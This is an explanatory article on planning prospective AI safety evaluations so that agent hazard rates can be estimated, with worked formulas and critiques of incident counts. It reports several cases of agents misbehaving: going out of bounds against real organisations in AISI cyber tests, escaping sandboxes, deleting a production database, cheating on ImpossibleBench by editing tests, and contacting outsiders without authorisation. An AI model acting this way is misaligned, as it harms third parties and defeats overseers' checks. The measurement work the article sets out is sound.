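# Planning AI safety evaluations in advance so that failure rates can be estimated

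## Why incident counts do not give a hazard rate

The hazard rate of an AI system is the probability that it causes a defined harmful event in the next unit of use. Epidemiologists estimate such rates for diseases, and reliability engineers estimate them for pumps, aircraft parts and software, but few estimates exist for AI systems. The public data come from incident databases, which editors and automated news searches fill after something has gone wrong. Readers tend to mistake a longer list of incidents for evidence of a more dangerous technology.

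In a prospective evaluation, the evaluator fixes the tasks, conditions, scoring and stopping rule before seeing any results, then runs the system and counts the failures. Clinical trials have worked like this for decades. A prospective evaluation costs far more than collecting incidents from the news, and the argument for spending more depends on the information missing from news reports.

Suppose an operator allows a coding agent up to 50 tool calls per task. A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, using tool calls to read files, run tests or query a database. A run is one execution of one task, from start to recorded end. The harmful event is the agent altering production data (the live records a business depends on) without authority. Such an event reportedly occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live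 production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among 487 records of events involving AI agents.

For this agent, the hazard rate at the 30th tool call is the chance that it makes an unauthorised change on that call, given that the run has not ended before then. A small rate per call can add up to a considerable risk over 50 calls.

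Exposure is the amount of use in which the event could have happened, counted in runs, tool calls, hours or conversations. If the event requires access to the production database, a run in which the agent has no credentials for that database adds no exposure, however long it lasts. A rate is identified if enough of the planned data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Even a million records may not identify a rate, just as measuring a rectangle's area precisely does not determine its width.

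The word "hazard" also has an older sense, a source of harm. The OECD, which runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, uses "incident" for an event that involves actual harm and "hazard" for one that could plausibly lead to harm, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. A hazard rate is a probability rather than a situation of this kind, so the coding agent's write access to a live database is an obvious hazard, but its hazard rate could still be very low.

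### What goes into a count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three factors that a raw incident count mixes together: how much people use the systems, how often harm occurs per unit of use, and how readily people observe and report it. As a formula:

incidents recorded = E × h × r

Here E is the exposure, h the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and r the share of those events that somebody notices and reports. Only h is relevant to how dangerous the system is to use.

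Suppose the coding agent runs 1 million times in its first year and alters production data in 1 run out of 10,000, and one fifth of the alterations are recorded in a public incident database. That makes 100 alterations and 20 recorded incidents. The developer then improves the agent so that it alters production data in only 1 run out of 20,000, and use grows to 4 million runs. If one fifth of the alterations are still recorded, there are now 200 alterations and 40 recorded incidents, so the incident count has doubled even though the rate per run has halved.

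Other second years would have produced the same 40:

| What changed in the second year | Runs | Alterations per 20,000 runs | Share reported | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer agent, four times the use | 4 million | 1 | 20% | 40 |
| Same agent, better reporting | 1 million | 2 | 40% | 40 |
| Agent twice as harmful | 1 million | 4 | 20% | 40 |

The rate in the bottom row is four times the rate in the top row, but someone who sees only the final column cannot tell which year took place. Ten more years of counts would not identify the rate, because each year adds one count and three new unknowns.

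The reporting share r depends on several steps. Somebody has to notice the altered records, connect them with the agent and tell someone outside the company, and an editor has to accept the report. Automated monitoring covers only part of the first step. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The law makes few of the remaining cases public. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and in the Californian and New York statutes on frontier AI as narrow. The EU authorities that receive reports have no mandate to publish them, and the two American statutes do not require public disclosure.

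Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The AI Incident Database, an open repository of press-reported cases, accepts alleged harms and near harms. The OECD's definition and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" both require that harm occurred, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. If the coding agent wiped a table and an engineer restored it from backup within a minute, the database would probably include the case, but the OECD and EU definitions would probably exclude it. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. One faulty release of the agent that damages the data of 300 customers could enter a database once or 300 times.

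### The published counts

The most quoted series comes from the AI Incident Database, as reported in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, after annual totals that stayed under 100 until 2022. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) adds the 2023 figure of 149 from the previous edition of the AI Index. The annual total therefore grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, or about 2.4-fold over the two years.

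Williams and Scurrell call these figures severe underestimates and read the rising curve as a sign of a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to assure safety. The gap may be widening, but the incident counts are not enough to show it. If reporting habits stayed the same between 2023 and 2025, harm per use fell if the use of AI systems grew more than 2.4-fold, and rose if use grew less than that. If use grew more than 2.4-fold and journalists also became more interested in AI stories, harm per use fell even further.

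The OECD monitor, which automatically collects news in many languages, recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. At that average, a year would bring about 3,900 incidents, more than ten times the 362 that the human editors of the AI Incident Database logged for 2025. Both projects track the same technology, so the gap comes from how they search and what they include. It is a fair indication of how much r can change while h stays the same. Stanford HAI also notes that the human-edited database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, and that editors keep adding incidents to past years, so even the total for 2024 is provisional.

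Database entries also don't correspond one-to-one with harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users who had come to it for support. They found two entries for 2024, each an individual case, and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. They estimated that these twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold while the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold, and most of that increase in harms probably reflects a change in what somebody chose to publish.

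### Repairs, and what they assume

To deal with these problems, incident researchers have borrowed remedies from public health, where case counts are also late and incomplete. The most obvious remedy is to divide the number of incidents by a measure of exposure. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an exposure proxy when nobody publishes the true exposure. The proxy is a quantity that they expect to rise and fall with use. For self-driving cars they have a good one, the autonomous miles in the records of California's Department of Motor Vehicles. For deepfakes they use a weaker proxy, GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that programmers give to software projects. They add up the stars of eight major deepfake repositories and halve each star's weight every 24 months.

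Dividing the incident count by a proxy gives a usable rate only if the proxy stays proportional to the opportunities for harm. Miles come close, but stars do not, because a person can give a star without ever making a video, let alone a fraudulent one. For the coding agent, the natural proxy would be subscriptions. But if customers began to hand over database credentials that they had previously withheld, the opportunities for harm would jump while the number of subscriptions stayed the same.

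Reports also arrive late. Across 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days, so the most recent months look safer than they were. To correct for this, the analyst estimates the distribution of past delays and scales recent counts up. If half of all reports arrive within six months, the analyst doubles the count for the month six months back. This method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, and it accounts only for incidents that are eventually reported, so it misses any alteration that nobody notices.

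For deepfakes, the team also adjusts for media attention, measured by the volume of Google searches. This assumes that attention drives reporting and does not itself follow harm. But a surge in deepfake fraud may well cause a surge in searches for "deepfake", and the adjustment would then remove part of the increase in harm that the analyst wants to measure.

Abraham and colleagues compared the press-based series for self-driving cars with the collision reports that California law requires, and concluded that their own pipeline and all similar ones are inadequate for determining risk. They propose instead that panels of experts, aided by the models, assign each type of incident to one of six phases, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". A regulator can act on a phase, but a phase is not a probability, so it can't be multiplied by next year's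 number of runs to give an expected number of incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues give up the level of the rate and try to keep its direction. With C for the recorded count and subscripts for two periods, the formula above gives:

(C₂ / C₁) ÷ (E₂ / E₁) = (h₂ / h₁) × (r₂ / r₁)

If the reporting share is the same in both periods, the last factor equals 1, and comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of exposure shows whether harm per use is rising. They then classify each type of harm by its trends in exposure and harm per use. A type of harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and exposure is not falling, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising and harm per use is not. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling and harm per use is not, and "receding" if harm per use is falling and exposure is not rising.

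The method works in the first row of the table, where incidents doubled and runs quadrupled, so harm per run halved. It fails in the second row because the reporting share doubled, so the method would show harm rising when it had not. The method assumes a constant reporting share, which is a lot to assume for years in which AI became front-page news and the first reporting laws took effect. Mengesha and colleagues do guard against overreach by requiring the analyst to abstain when experts can only place a quantity within a range that spans more than a factor of 100.

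Exact exposure data would remove only one of the unknowns. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine the crash reports that US regulators require for automated driving. Several reports may concern the same crash, companies differ in how much they learn about their own crashes, and the reports do not include mileage. Lin and colleagues class an analysis of 7.14 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars as stronger evidence because it did include mileage, but its comparison with human drivers still depends on matching places, roads and conditions. They recommend an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the outcome, exposure, domain and comparator that the analyst completes before interpreting operational data as evidence of performance. This is sound advice for data already gathered for another purpose. In a prospective evaluation, the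 evaluator writes this statement before any data exist, while it is still possible to decide what to collect.

### What incident records are good for

Kumar and colleagues state that their registry cannot supply failure rates. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved harm to a real party. Across the full registry, 87 of the 92 safety failures without an attacker involved real harm, compared with 2 of the 199 vulnerabilities that came to light through responsible disclosure (telling the vendor about a flaw so that it can fix it). The 24% share therefore depends largely on how many security researchers filed reports, so it cannot be used as a failure rate. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources, the share rose to 40%.

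The same caution applies to the most suggestive comparison in the registry. Of the records on fully autonomous systems, 54% involve real harm, compared with 8% of those on systems that ask for approval. Approval prompts may prevent harm, but these percentages don't show that they do, because the approval group contains hardly any records from the field and the comparison is mostly between different kinds of report.

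The registry is good at showing how agents fail. Each record notes what the system had access to, who or what acted, and how the failure started. Kumar and colleagues compare these records with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Together, the cases cover three of the registry's twelve points of entry. Because every case requires an attacker, InjecAgent excludes the registry's 92 attacker-free failures. It would also exclude the coding agent that overzealously alters production data, and an evaluator who had relied on the benchmark alone would not have thought to count that event.

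Incident reports are useful. Sidhu and colleagues stress that deployment produces failures that no prior assessment anticipated, and a single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can occur. Investigators can then look for its cause, and evaluators can rebuild tests from the case. But estimating how often the failure occurs requires a denominator.

### 122 runs with a denominator

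In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an incident in data that included the total number of runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, one existing and one new. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. Staff put seven models through the two ranges in 122 runs. They deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most that the models could do.

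On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the evaluations. Over the following days, staff reviewed all the runs using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

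This is far better evidence about frequency than any database entry. The number of runs is known, and because staff reviewed all of them, the reporting share must be close to 1. Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion that works well for small counts, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. However, it is unclear what the 8.2% is a rate of.

The overall rate is an average across models whose individual rates differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. By subtraction, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the remaining five models in none of their 44. A different mix of models could have produced an overall rate anywhere from zero to about 21%.

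The Wilson interval also requires independent runs, and these were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours that arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. Ten runs that partly share a cause provide less information than ten independent ones, so the true uncertainty is greater than the interval indicates, but nobody can calculate how much greater from the published figures.

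The more serious problem is that nobody had planned to count unsanctioned actions before an alarm went off. Investigators decided afterwards what kind of behaviour to look for and how to divide it into cases. They could have reported 19 actions, 10 runs or a handful of episodes, and each choice gives a different rate. They examined the 122 runs because something had happened in them. AISI is now auditing its earlier evaluations for comparable behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. If it finds thousands of clean runs, the 8.2% will look like the rate from the worst week of a long series. Staff also stopped testing when they discovered the event, so the sample size may itself depend on the result.

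The conditions were also unusual. An error in some prompts led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and the agents were not specifically told to leave outside people and systems alone. The institute says it cannot yet state how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, and Eurasia Review warns against reading the numbers as a failure rate for commercial AI.

A second count from the same summer shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is about 1 run in 47,000, compared with AISI's 1 in 12. The difference does not show that Anthropic's models behaved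 thousands of times better, and one of the three incidents involved Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic's test environments were supposed to have no internet connection, and the models got out through a misconfiguration. If most of the runs were properly sealed, the event could not have happened in them, and they should not count as exposure. The two reviews also looked for different events.

Neither organisation was trying to estimate a hazard rate, and it would be unfair to fault them for not having done so. Someone who does want the rate for the coding agent has to settle these matters while the results are still unknown. The plan starts from the event (an unauthorised alteration of production data) and the unit of exposure, and then fixes:

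- the task distribution, meaning the population of tasks that the rate refers to and the probability of drawing each kind;
- the model version, so that the runs all test one system;
- the compute budget, the most attempts, tokens or time that a run may use, which for this agent includes the limit of 50 tool calls;
- the access mode, or how the evaluator reaches the model: through a public interface, with tools, or with the model's weights in hand;
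- the safeguards that stay switched on during a run, such as refusals, classifiers, permissions and monitoring;
- the severity rule, a written rule that decides which outcomes count as the event and how serious each one is;
- the stopping boundary, which states at what results or sample size data collection ends.

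## Defining the event, the unit of exposure and the rate

The definition "unauthorised alteration of production data" is too vague for counting events in a log. Suppose the coding agent sends three commands to delete a table of customers, and the database rejects all three because the agent lacks permission. An evaluator could count three events because there were three commands, one event because they were all attempts to delete the same table, or none because no data changed.

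Published evaluations differ on this point. *HazardAuditor* (2026), which trains monitors for agents that operate computers, labels a run unsafe once the agent makes an unauthorised tool call, whether or not the call succeeds. *Workerville* (2026), which studies agent safety from the viewpoint of organisational behaviour, counts only changes that take effect as unsafe, so a failed call is safe. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments, counts every prohibited operation that the agent tries, blocked or not, and reports the mean number per run. For the three rejected deletions, these rules would give one unsafe run, no unsafe runs and three attempts, respectively.

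The coding agent's operator suffers a loss when data change, so its plan defines the event by its effect, as the first tool call in a run that changes production data without authorization. Each run therefore contributes at most one event, however many tables the agent damages. The unit of exposure is one tool call, because the agent can reach the data only through tool calls and the operator's limit is set at 50 calls. The log records rejected attempts under a separate code.

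After choosing a unit, evaluators still have to decide which units count as exposure. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a set of 14 office jobs, such as coding invoices, with a budget of 20 or 32 tool steps. Each job included one item that could be completed only with a forbidden tool. The agents never used that tool in 840 runs. In many runs, a message also told the agent that the forbidden tool counted towards its target, which is the temptation a sceptic would most want to test. But the message usually arrived after the agent had already set aside the item that required the tool. It arrived early enough to tempt the agent in only 30 runs.

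If the runs were independent, no uses in 840 runs would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of up to 0.36% of runs, and no uses in 30 runs with a rate of up to 9.5%. Only 30 runs count as exposure for the question of whether the agent breaks a rule when it knows that doing so would be to its advantage, and the other 810 add little evidence.

### Three ways for a run to end

Most runs of the coding agent end without any harm, and the way they end affects the risk. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts, which for this agent are tool calls. Each attempt can end the run in one of three ways:

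- authorised completion, with probability s;
- a safe stop, in which the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human and takes no further action, with probability g;
- an out-of-scope effect, here an alteration of production data, with probability e.

Otherwise the run continues until it uses up its budget of K attempts. The three probabilities apply only to runs that are still going, so e is the hazard rate. Statisticians call such endings competing risks, because a run that ends in one way can no longer end in another. The operator mainly wants to know the cumulative incidence of alterations. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) defines cumulative incidence in the standard way, as the probability that the first event has happened by a given time and is of a given type.

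If the hazards are the same on every call, the formula is short. Let h = s + g + e be the chance that a call ends the run in any way (in the incident formula of the previous section, h stood for harm per unit of use). For the alteration to happen on call t, the run has to survive t − 1 calls and then end in an alteration, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1) × e. Adding these terms from the first call to the Kth gives the cumulative incidence F:

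F(K) = (e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

The last factor is the chance that the run has ended by call K, and e / h is the share of endings that are alterations.

Suppose that on each call the agent has a 5% chance of completing the task (s = 0.05), a 2% chance of stopping safely (g = 0.02) and a 1 in 10,000 chance of altering production data (e = 0.0001). These are invented figures. Suppose also that some tasks are impossible within the agent's authority, perhaps because a file is missing, so that s = 0. The formula then gives:

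| Task | Budget | Completed | Stopped safely | Altered data | Ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 10 calls | 36.8% | 14.7% | 0.07% | 48.3% |
| Solvable | 50 calls | 69.4% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 2.6% |
| Impossible | 10 calls | 0% | 18.3% | 0.09% | 81.6% |
| Impossible | 50 calls | 0% | 63.5% | 0.32% | 36.2% |

The hazard rate is 1 in 10,000 in every row, but the risk per run varies more than fourfold because exposure differs. With constant hazards, F(K) equals e times the average number of calls per run. That average is 7.4 on solvable tasks with a budget of 10, 13.9 on solvable tasks with a budget of 50, and 31.7 on impossible tasks with a budget of 50. In this example, impossible tasks carry more risk per run only because the agent makes more calls on them.

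A developer that reports that its agent altered data in 0.07% of runs could therefore have the same agent as a competitor that reports 0.32%. Readers need the budget to interpret such a rate, but the budget alone is not enough. Bouke describes two agents that each have a budget of 10 attempts and never stop safely. On each attempt, one has a 1% chance of completion and a 1% chance of an out-of-scope effect, and the other has a 10% chance of each. The ratio of the two chances is the same for both agents, but the cumulative incidence of out-of-scope effects is 9.2% for the first and 44.6% for the second, because the second reaches one of the two outcomes much sooner.

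As the budget grows, F(K) approaches e / h. For the coding agent, this limit is 0.14% on solvable tasks and 0.50% on impossible ones. An agent that can neither complete the task nor stop has e / h = 1, so it will eventually alter the data however small e is. On impossible tasks, g is therefore as important as e.

Bouke also turns the formula round to find the largest budget that keeps the risk within a tolerance ε:

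K_max = ln(1 − εh / e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If the operator accepts a risk of 0.1% per run, the coding agent may make up to 16 calls on solvable tasks and 11 on impossible ones. If the operator accepts 0.2%, impossible tasks need a limit of 25 calls, but solvable tasks need no limit because their risk per run never reaches 0.2%. Bouke warns that these limits hold only if the hazards stay constant and don't depend on the budget. An operator should therefore check them against data and not treat them as a guarantee.

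Treating completed and stopped runs as censored, as if the evaluator had lost sight of them, makes an ordinary survival curve overstate the risk. For the coding agent on solvable tasks, this method gives 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 = 0.50%, about 3.6 times the correct 0.14%. The 0.50% figure is the risk for an imaginary agent that never finishes and never gives up. *ATLAS* (2026), a method for survival analysis, explicitly warns against reading such single-cause curves as cumulative incidence.

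*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) could use ordinary survival curves because runs ended early only when the agent claimed its reward too soon. Runs without a claim continued to a fixed cut-off at step 20. The paper shows that per-step hazards of agent behaviour can be measured, but most deployed agents have more than one way to finish a run.

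### Attempts and effects

The alteration of production data requires two things: the agent has to try, and the database has to let it. Bouke splits the hazard accordingly:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt on a given call, and b is the chance that such an attempt takes effect. An e of 1 in 10,000 could come from an agent that tries once in 10,000 calls on a database that blocks nothing (b = 1), or from one that tries once in 1,000 calls on a database that blocks nine attempts out of ten (b = 0.1).

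A count of altered databases does not distinguish the two cases. If a customer then gives the agent administrator credentials, so that every attempt succeeds, the risk over 50 calls on a solvable task stays at 0.14% for the agent that rarely tries but rises to about 1.4% for the agent that tries ten times as often. An evaluator who counted only effects would have had no warning of this increase.

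Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure attempts and effects separately in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They built a simulated bank whose rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and the splitting of a larger sum into several transfers. They gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, ordinary requests to move money, some complicated by arithmetic, ambiguous wording or claims of authority. They tested each request in three settings: without tools, with tools in a "Hard World" that blocked prohibited transfers, and with tools in a "Soft World" that recorded them but let them through.

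When the requests involved arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of Hard World runs and completed one in 41% of Soft World runs. Without tools, the same model never gave advice that broke the rules. Bouke treats the 82% and the 41% as values of a and ab from the same runs, which would make b one half.

However, they come from different runs, and the Soft World was supposed to let everything through. In that world b should be 1, so the share of runs with an effect should equal the share with an attempt. If both figures are right, the model probably behaved differently in the two worlds. An example in the paper also suggests this. When asked to move $2,000, the agent sent the full amount in the Hard World but split it into two transfers of $1,000 in the Soft World. The sample sizes are also unclear, since Yu and colleagues give 50 scenarios per type of request and setting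 in one place and 100 in another, and 41% of 50 isn't a whole number of runs.

The study supports the point that a count of completed violations can miss many attempts, but it does not estimate b. To estimate b, an evaluator has to record, in the same run, whether the environment let each attempt through.

Bouke cites one other evaluation with both numbers, in which 23 of 25 runs contained a prohibited attempt and 3 contained a prohibited effect. Even there, 3 out of 23 is a ratio of runs rather than attempts. A blocked agent may try again, and with b = 0.1 per attempt, an agent that tries ten times per run will get through at least once in 65% of its runs. The coding agent's log therefore needs one entry per attempt.

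The agent's inclination to try, a, depends on the tools it can see and on what happened to its earlier attempts, while b depends on which attempt it chooses. For example, a coding agent that finds a deletion blocked may give up on the database or look for an administrator's password. Bouke therefore rejects treating a as a property of the agent and b as a property of the environment, which would let a developer publish a and each customer multiply it by their own b. The product e = ab is exact only when both factors refer to the same runs under the same conditions.

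The split is still useful for choosing a remedy. Training and instructions mainly reduce a, while permissions and isolation mainly reduce b, and halving either one halves e. The split also explains why we can learn so little about a from incident reports. People write reports when an attempt succeeds, so the earlier blocked attempts are usually missing. Of the 22 incidents Bouke reviewed, 20 involved an effect outside the permitted scope.

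### Safe stopping as an outcome

Many benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded, so they count an agent that reports that a task is impossible the same as one that tries everything and fails. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) illustrates what this hides.

ImpossibleBench took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that returns 2 when the test passes only if it returns 3. Agents were instructed to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any run that passed must have involved a shortcut. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true. On 349 such tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection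 of real software problems, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time when the tests contradicted one another.

Zhong and colleagues then gave the models an alternative to cheating. An agent that found an error in the task could submit a phrase that flagged it for human intervention and immediately ended the run. Among OpenAI's models, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. The effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

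In the model, these tasks have s = 0, so a run can end only in a stop, a shortcut or an exhausted budget. The flag gives the agent an easy way to stop, and the simplest explanation for the drop is that the agent stopped before it cheated. Another possible explanation is that the presence of the flag made the agent less inclined to cheat.

The flag could lower the share of runs in which a model cheats without changing its chance of cheating per turn. Suppose that GPT-5, without the flag, never stops early and has the same chance of cheating on each of 50 turns. If it cheats in 54% of runs, that chance is 1.5%. If the flag leaves that chance unchanged but gives the model a 16% chance of stopping on each turn, it cheats in 9% of runs. The share would also fall to 9% if the model never used the flag and its chance of cheating dropped to 0.2% per turn.

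Under the first explanation, the model is as inclined to cheat as before, and cheating would return to its full rate in any product without a flag. Under the second, the model has become about eight times less likely to cheat on each turn. Bouke notes that the published totals fit both explanations, because the benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome. A log of how each run ended, and on which turn, would largely settle the question.

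ImpossibleBench also offers some evidence on budgets. When the models could submit several answers and see which tests failed, the average cheating rate on the same kind of task rose from 33% to 38%. Longer exposure probably explains part of the increase, but repeated failure may also have made the models more likely to take shortcuts, in which case the hazard rose during the run.

Agents sometimes try to stop and cannot. Bouke quotes Anthropic's account of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abandon a task with an abort command. The command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the model "attempted to give up seven more times". The model had a strong tendency to stop, but its measured g was zero because the test software never carried out the command. The evaluator of the coding agent should check that the stop command works before the first run, and log each use of it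 and its result.

A safe stop also needs a careful definition. In a test that Anthropic described in 2025, an agent contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. It had escalated to humans, but not to any its operator had authorised it to contact, and Bouke classes this as an out-of-scope effect. For the coding agent, a stop is safe if the agent submits the "cannot complete" command or messages the task's owner, and then makes no further calls. If the agent stops after altering the data, the event still counts, and the evaluator records the stop separately because it may affect how much damage follows.

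### What the log must contain

Bouke gives three conditions under which these quantities can be determined from a log, and found that none of the 102 evaluations in a recent audit released everything required.

The evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as one attempt and use that definition for every agent. For example, one coding agent might send ten database commands in a single script while another sends them in ten separate calls. If the two are equally likely to cause damage with each command, the first will have roughly ten times the hazard per call and will appear to use a much smaller share of its budget. The plan can count the script as one call, since the operator's limit works that way, but it then has to do so throughout. Comparing the two agents' hazards per call would still be misleading, so it is safer to compare their cumulative incidence over the same set of tasks.

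The design has to determine when runs are censored. A run that reaches its 50th call without an outcome does not bias the estimate, because the evaluator chose the limit before the run began, independently of what the agent was about to do. A supervisor who halts any run that looks dangerous, however, can bias it. Suppose 14 runs out of 10,000 would have ended in an alteration, and the supervisor steps in just before 10 of them. If the evaluator treats the halted runs as censored, the estimate falls to about 0.04%, less than a third of the true 0.14% risk without a supervisor.

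The remedy is to record the halt as a fourth ending, with its own hazard. The 0.04% is then the risk when this supervisor is watching. A monitor that only observes does not change how runs end, but if the agent hides its actions from the monitor, both a and e will be too low.

Bouke's last condition concerns b. The evaluator either logs blocked attempts separately from successful ones or builds an environment in which b is known, such as a copy of the database that accepts every command. With such a copy, the evaluator can measure a directly, because b = 1 and every attempt produces an effect, but cannot observe what the agent does after a block.

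From such a log, the evaluator estimates the hazard at each call by dividing the number of runs that altered data on that call by the number still in progress when it began. The evaluator then multiplies each hazard by the share of runs that had survived until then and adds up the results call by call to get the cumulative incidence. This is the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which does not require constant hazards. For instance, if 5,000 of 10,000 runs are still in progress at the tenth call and one of them alters data on that call, the estimated hazard is 1 in 5,000 and the cumulative incidence rises by 1 in 10,000.

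When every run has the same budget and none drops out early, the sum equals the share of runs in which an alteration happened. An operator who only wants the risk over 50 calls can therefore divide the number of runs with an alteration by the total number of runs. The operator also needs to know when each run ended if some runs crash, or if they also want the risk at 10 calls.

Even then, the estimate for 10 calls is reliable only if the agent did not know its budget. An agent that knows it has two calls left may take a risk it would have avoided with 40 left. Bouke points out that the estimate still holds for the budget tested, but that applying it to a different budget requires further assumptions. The plan therefore has to state whether the agent can see how many calls remain.

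### Falling hazards and mixed tasks

The hazards used so far are constant only for convenience. An agent may become more dangerous as errors pile up, or less dangerous once it has learned its environment. If every task has only one run, we can't check for this by calculating the hazard at each call and seeing whether it rises or falls.

Consider ordinary failures, which are more common than harmful events and so make for easier arithmetic. Half of the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure on every step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance on every step. The hazard is constant in both groups. An evaluator who does not know which tasks are hard sees only the pooled figures:

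| Step | Easy runs surviving so far | Hard runs surviving so far | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 11 | 90% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 31 | 74% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 51 | 61% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The pooled hazard falls by a factor of five, although no task becomes safer, because runs on hard tasks fail early and the runs that remain are mostly on easy tasks. A set of identical tasks whose hazard fell from 5.5% to 1.1% would produce the same column, so with one run per task, no amount of data could distinguish the two cases.

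This confusion has affected the reading of some widely quoted data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for the results. If an agent had a constant chance of failure per minute of human time, it would have a half-life like that of a radioactive atom, and its horizon for 80% success would be about a third of its horizon for 50% success. Kwa and colleagues had found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long, so success on long tasks declines more slowly than a half-life would predict. In February 2026, Ord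 dropped the assumption of a constant hazard, or chance of failure per minute, and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard systematically declines.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot support that conclusion. If the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the usual fitted curve is consistent with constant hazards on tasks of varying difficulty. It is also consistent with hazards that rise within every task, if the tasks differ enough. The curve limits how steeply the hazard can fall within tasks, but it cannot show that the hazard falls at all. Ord had mentioned the effect of averaging over different rates in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

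Running each task more than once helps show whether tasks differ in difficulty. In the example above, 62.7% of runs survive ten steps. If all tasks were identical, two independent runs of the same task would both survive ten steps in 0.627 × 0.627 = 39% of cases. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, both survive in 47% of cases, because if one run of a task survives, the task is probably easy.

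That 47% is also exactly the share of single runs that survive 20 steps. When the hazard is constant within a task, two ten-step runs carry the same risk as one 20-step run, whether the task is easy or hard. If the hazard rises within a task, the second half of a 20-step run is riskier than a fresh ten-step run, so a single run with the same risk as the two ten-step runs is shorter than 20 steps. If the hazard falls, that single run is longer than 20 steps.

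Zhao turns this into a test using d, the number of times a task's length must double before a single run is only as likely to succeed as two runs at the original length are to both succeed (d is 1/k in Zhao's notation). A constant hazard gives d = 1, a rising one gives d below 1 and a falling one gives d above 1. Zhao first derives this for hazards that follow a particular mathematical form, then shows without assuming that form that d is at least 1 if the average hazard up to each point never increases.

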